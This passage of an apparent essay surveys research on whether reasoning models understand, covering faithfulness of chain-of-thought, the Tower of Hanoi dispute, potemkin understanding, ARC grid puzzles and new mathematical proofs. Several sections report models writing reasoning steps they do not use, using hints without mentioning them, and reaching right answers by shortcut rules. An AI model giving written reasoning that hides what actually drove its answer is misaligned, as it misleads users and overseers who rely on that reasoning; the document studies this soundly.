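Some of this may come from errors in the training data. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the process in small transformers that learned to write sums such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the reasoning step. A network can compute the final number from that step with one operation, or from the question with two.

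If all the training examples are correct, both methods give perfect predictions, so the data favours neither. The networks still learned to use the step. When the researchers replaced the 18 with another number, the answer changed to match. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias towards simple rules. To test the idea, they made the question harder by using three operations instead of two, and the networks relied on the step even more.

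The researchers also added errors to the training data by changing the number in the middle step of some examples and leaving the final answer unchanged. A network that used the step to get its answer would get these examples wrong, while one that worked directly from the question would get them right. The networks kept using the step when the error rate was below a certain level. Above that level, they soon stopped using it but still wrote it.

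The change could also happen during a single training run. With errors in 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions, the network first learned the format and then learned to calculate from the step. Later, whenever the step and the question disagreed, it gave all 97 numbers almost equal probability, so it had evidently learned to detect the disagreement. In the end it calculated from the question alone. When the errors were mostly in the questions, it continued to rely on the step.

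Human writing contains many examples of muddled working followed by a correct answer copied from an answer key, so language models may learn to bypass their written steps for the same reason. But these networks had only three layers and learned only by predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful text, and the maze experiments support his view. Jia and colleagues tried to create that incentive by preventing models from going directly from question to answer during reinforcement learning. In their experiments, models trained this way disclosed their shortcuts more often.

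### Memory jogging or working memory?

Kambhampati explains this by proposing that a reasoning model does *approximate retrieval*. It pieces together something that resembles the many worked solutions in its training data, rather than looking up an exact answer or following a procedure. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the text a model writes to mumbling because it makes retrieval more likely to succeed. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue more formally in *Position* that a given problem may have some additional text that makes the model more likely to solve it, and that training teaches the model to write such text. On this account, the text can help even if it makes no sense to a reader.

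The account easily explains the dots, the irrelevant mazes and the decorative steps. It also explains why reasoning models improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where there are many worked examples and a computer can check the results. Kambhampati also argues that describing each step correctly is much harder than guessing the solution, but this isn't always true. In the experiment by Pengmei and colleagues on combining facts, only the transformers that wrote the steps could answer the new questions.

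The invented names are also a problem for Kambhampati's view. If the words only helped the model retrieve an answer from memory, switching "Norv" to "Dray" inside the network should have made its answer unpredictably worse. Instead, the model usually produced "Ulbo", the answer that follows from "Dray". Kambhampati could reply that this is also retrieval, with each result serving as the cue for the next. But then the content of the words matters a great deal, and a series of retrievals in which each depends on the last is hard to distinguish from step-by-step reasoning.

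A different explanation is that models use the text when they have to. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx, which found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model can't do the task without them. A model can solve an easy problem without the text, but if a problem takes more sequential steps than one pass through the layers allows, the model has to write down some intermediate results and use them in later steps.

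Several of the experiments support this. Du and colleagues found that problems from a hard mathematics competition nearly always had at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the answer, while easy school problems had fewer such steps. Basu and Chakraborty found that removing a sentence changed Claude's verdict on an invented review 3% of the time when the review contained a single clue, but 35% of the time when it contained conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. But in one experiment, the influence of Qwen3-1.7B's written steps fell from 68% on problems with two steps to 30% on problems with six, even though the researchers counted only runs that had ended in the right answer. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the influence stayed between 75% and 79% throughout. So a model may also have to be good enough at a task to make proper use of its written steps.

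Each account seems right about different cases, and the second explains more of the evidence on hard problems. Even on those problems, the text may not fully describe the computation. If a model can't reach the answer without writing down an intermediate result such as 108, that result will appear in the text, but the model can use a hint without mentioning it or multiply without explaining how.

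### Would people pass the same tests?

Kambhampati and colleagues mention that people often explain their thinking to teach or convince others, and that these explanations may reveal little about the thinking itself. They cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the far-right pair but gave reasons such as the knit, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them. This closely resembles Turpin's result, with position in place of the misleading cue.

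The replacement test has a human version. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People didn't notice most of the swaps, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, so those explanations can't have described how they chose.

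People do much better when they need to write things down. If someone alters a subtotal in an accountant's notes, the final total will be wrong unless the accountant notices. A chain of thought can contain both notes like these and explanations of quick judgements. The text a model writes before its commitment boundary is more like the accountant's notes, while later text is often more like the shopper's reasons, although the model may still catch a mistake while writing it.

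A mathematician who sees that a theorem is true before writing the proof would also fail some of these tests, since deleting half the proof wouldn't change the mathematician's mind. We wouldn't deny that the mathematician understands the theorem. Anyone competent can check the proof, regardless of how its author came to believe the result. A patient who reads a model's reasons for a diagnosis is in a worse position, because the reasons may be medically sound in general and still leave out the hint that led the model to its answer. Kambhampati's group found that showing people a model's reasoning made them trust its answers more, whether or not the answers were right.

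## What successes on new problems and odd failures show

In May 2026 a reasoning model solved a geometry problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1946. A year earlier, researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models couldn't move a stack of ten disks from one peg to another, even when given the method.

People draw opposite conclusions from events like these. Some say a system that solves a truly new problem must have understood it, because it had nothing to copy. Others say a system can't have understood a subject if it makes mistakes that nobody who understood it would make. Both could be right if a model understood geometry but not disks, but that is less plausible because disks are a much simpler subject.

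### Disks, boats and blocks

*The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), uses four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the other three puzzles, the player swaps two rows of checkers, takes pairs of people across a river in a small boat, or rearranges stacks of blocks.

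Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both almost never succeeded. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

The models also did no better when the prompt contained the full solution method, though following a method should be much easier than devising one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made its first mistake before move 50. It also failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web.

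Part of the study was wrong because Shojaee and colleagues counted impossible puzzles as failures. Lawsen (2025) pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. That comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen also argued that models cut long solutions short by choice, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials.

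The other two objections are weaker. A solution for nine disks takes about 5,000 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, and the models could write 64,000. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could produce it from memory.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. But on solvable river crossings, Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the length of the answer explains only some of Apple's results.

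Small slips may explain much of the rest, since they add up over a long chain of steps. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would solve the puzzle with five disks about 73% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time, and with ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. This would look like a sudden collapse even though the model was no worse at any single move. It would also explain why the written method didn't help, since the model would still have trouble carrying it out. It doesn't explain why Claude went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

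*LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and asks them to write both the next move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model recorded wrongly.

### Do newer models have the same trouble?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how companies had trained older models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, and that someone should repeat the tests. He may well be right about these puzzles, but he gave no figures.

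A different task suggests that the underlying weakness has lasted longer. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) used a formal logic puzzle that we can picture as a lamp with a long list of rules. Each rule names one main switch and three of twelve small switches, and flips the lamp if all four are on. The model sees the rules so far and 32 records of switch settings, each with the lamp's final state. It must work out which three small switches the next rule names. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

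To solve the puzzle, the model first has to work out how often the known rules flipped the lamp in each record. Each check is trivial, but 255 known rules and 32 records require 8,160 checks. Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with and without the ability to write and run programs.

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | GPT-5.6 Sol, with programs | Claude Opus 4.8, text only | Claude Opus 4.8, with programs |
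|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, so if OpenAI fixed the problem with disks, it did not fix the difficulty with long calculations in general. Both models evidently had a correct method, because they could write a program that carried it out, but they couldn't work through thousands of steps in text without making mistakes. Koplow and colleagues found the same thing when they let two smaller models solve one step with a program and then stopped them from running programs. The working program was still in the models' context, but the models got fewer than 1% of the next steps right.

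A failure of this kind is weak evidence about whether a model understands. Someone who knows how to add could easily make a mistake somewhere in 8,000 sums. The mistake still matters in practice. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta that he wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

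### Defining a concept and misusing it

A failure is harder to excuse when the model has just defined the concept it misuses. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

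*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. If a model can misunderstand in ways that people never do, it might answer every question in such an exam correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

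In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept. The reported failure score for that task is 0.55 because the error rate is doubled so that guessing would score 1.

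*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this doubling inflates the numbers and that people, too, can often define something they can't apply. Both points are fair. Many students, for example, can say what a sonnet is but couldn't write one.

The post is less critical of another of the measurements, in which a model produces an example of a concept and then judges, in a separate conversation, whether the example fits. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The lowest scores were 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have come from models answering without reasoning first.

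The argument about exams also applies to mistakes, though Mancoridis and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. We usually take a ridiculous mistake as proof that someone hasn't understood, because people who understand something don't make mistakes like that. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, we can't assume that such a mistake means the same thing when a model makes it. So anyone who distrusts a model's exam results for this reason should also be slow to judge it by one absurd answer.

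### Shortcuts in grid puzzles

In Chollet's grid puzzles, known as ARC, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In 2025 the best models could match people on many of these puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the models had found the same rules as people.

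The researchers, most of them at the Santa Fe Institute, used 480 simple puzzles built around ideas such as inside and outside or top and bottom. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to produce the answer grid and state the rule. When it could use programs, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But in about 27% of those correct answers, its stated rule was wrong or missed the idea behind the puzzle, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers.

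In one puzzle, where numbers stood for colours, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

The comparison with people is not quite even. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, and they too might have noticed patterns in the numbers if given only those. Beger and colleagues reply that others had already taken high scores on the same numerical input as proof of humanlike abstraction, and their result does undermine that inference.

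When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures, it had the opposite problem. It stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. As with the long calculations, it sometimes had the right rule or method but failed to carry it out.

Stronger models from 2026 still had trouble using a rule in more than one way. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea of potemkin understanding to the grid puzzles. From the same few examples, a model had to write a program for the rule, tell correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the usual way. These three and two other models each passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 newly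 written ones.

These low figures partly reflect the scoring, which requires a model to pass all five tests. If failures were independent, a model that passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time, and a model that scored 8% would pass each test about 60% of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning, and there are no scores for people on the five tests. The clearest evidence of poor understanding is that models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then contradicted it in another test.

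In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues gave smaller, openly available models ten new grids for each of 1,600 puzzles. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Since a person who has grasped a rule can usually keep applying it, the model had mastered the rules of far fewer than 93% of the puzzles. But luck alone doesn't explain the 23%. The model got 63% of all the grids right, and if those successes had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right in only about 1% of the puzzles.

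Mondorf and colleagues also found that in the model's middle layers, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar representations even when the grids looked very different. They haven't yet altered these representations to see whether the answers change, so we don't know if the model uses them.

### The unit distance problem

Successes on solved problems are easy to doubt because the answer may have been in the training text. That doubt doesn't apply to the unit distance problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with sides one unit long that share a side, but the question is extremely hard for large *n*.

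No one had published a solution that the model could have memorized, and by Bubeck's account no proof checker helped it. The result is therefore clearer evidence of what a model can do on its own than some other successes, such as those of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on Lean to check its work. Kambhampati and Mitchell both told Quanta that AI systems do so well partly because ordinary software like this guides them or rejects their mistakes.

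Kambhampati accepts the result and said that "we are in wondrous times". He disagrees with Bubeck only about how the model produced the proof. He thinks it used approximate retrieval, which would mean it assembled the proof from memorized pieces of other arguments.

### Navier–Stokes

Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, by reaching infinite speed under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof.

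The checking shows that the proof is correct, but agents can also use a checker during the search to find which steps fail. An agent with this help needs less judgement than a mathematician working alone, because it can make more mistakes and still find a proof.

If every agent worked the whole time, the search took 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. That is far too little time to find a long proof by trying everything. If a proof has 100 steps and just ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^100 possible sequences, and an agent could try almost none of them in a century. The agents must have been good at telling which lines were promising, which is what Chollet says intuition does.

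It is less certain that the agents came up with the central idea. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's use of its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for finding the method, though they still had to complete a proof that nobody had published. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that a flow can break down without any outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

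Koplow and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution as a sign that language models can reason to some extent beyond their training. The same paper describes models losing track of a lamp. These findings are compatible if a proof requires a modest number of good choices, while keeping track of the lamp requires thousands of routine ones with no room for error.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

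By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup. It scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as ARC Prize confirmed in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model was the same both times, so the difference of nearly 30 points came from the software around it. We should credit the perfect score to the model and its setup together.

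Even the lower score is impressive, because memory is little use to a player who doesn't know the rules. Unlike most tests of causal reasoning, the games also require the model to choose its own interventions and learn from the results, instead of applying rules supplied in the question. On Pearl's and Woodward's views, this is much closer to understanding than answering questions about a text. But the games are small, and developers had eight months to prepare their models for games of this general kind. We can't infer from the score how well a model would experiment in a laboratory, where results are noisy and a solution isn't guaranteed.

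### Being right for the right reasons

Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold relies on very complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out, but biologists use it because it works. If a reasoning model can do the same for mathematics, we could verify its results without worrying about how it found them. Bubeck takes roughly this view and told Quanta that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do.

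Mitchell sees the appeal but thinks it isn't enough. She wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can rely on these systems, including in fields where answers are hard to check. Claude's rule about the second smallest number, for example, gave the right colour and would have passed a test that checked only the answer, but it would fail once someone changed the numbering. We can check a proof step by step, but a doctor who uses a model to interpret scans has no such guarantee about the next patient, and so depends more on the model's method.

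Even in mathematics, a correct result no longer shows that the person who submits it understands it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules for 2027, authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

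The committee was writing about human authors, not about whether the AI understands, but its remedy would suit a model just as well. Beyond the proof itself, a good explanation covers why the approach works and which step would fail if the problem were slightly different, as the proof about √2 fails for √4. Researchers could ask a model such questions about its own new theorem, where no textbook contains the answers.

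### What novelty rules out

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was watching for tiny movements people made when he reached the right number, and that he did badly if the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell uses the story as a warning about AI in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The warning applies well to tests whose answers are already in the training text, but not to the unit distance problem, because nobody knew the answer before the model solved it.

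A new result therefore rules out plain recall, including any lookup table like Block's, because nobody could have put the answer in the table. It is also strong evidence against the idea that language models only repeat what people have written.

A model that solves a new problem may still have combined old pieces in a new way. Kambhampati would call this retrieval rather than reasoning. Koplow and colleagues think that people also solve new problems by recombining relationships they have already learned. If they are right, building a proof from familiar parts is no evidence that a model didn't understand it. An inability to say what the parts contribute, or to adapt them when the problem changes, would be evidence that it didn't.

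We also cannot tell from one success how far a model's understanding extends. In the 1990s a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and its skill was of no use outside chess. Language models are far more general, but the lamp and the grid puzzles show that their abilities are still uneven. A model that has proved a hard theorem may need a program to keep track of some switches, much as a good mathematician may need a calculator. A model that states a rule correctly and then contradicts it is more worrying, because an outside tool would not fix that problem.
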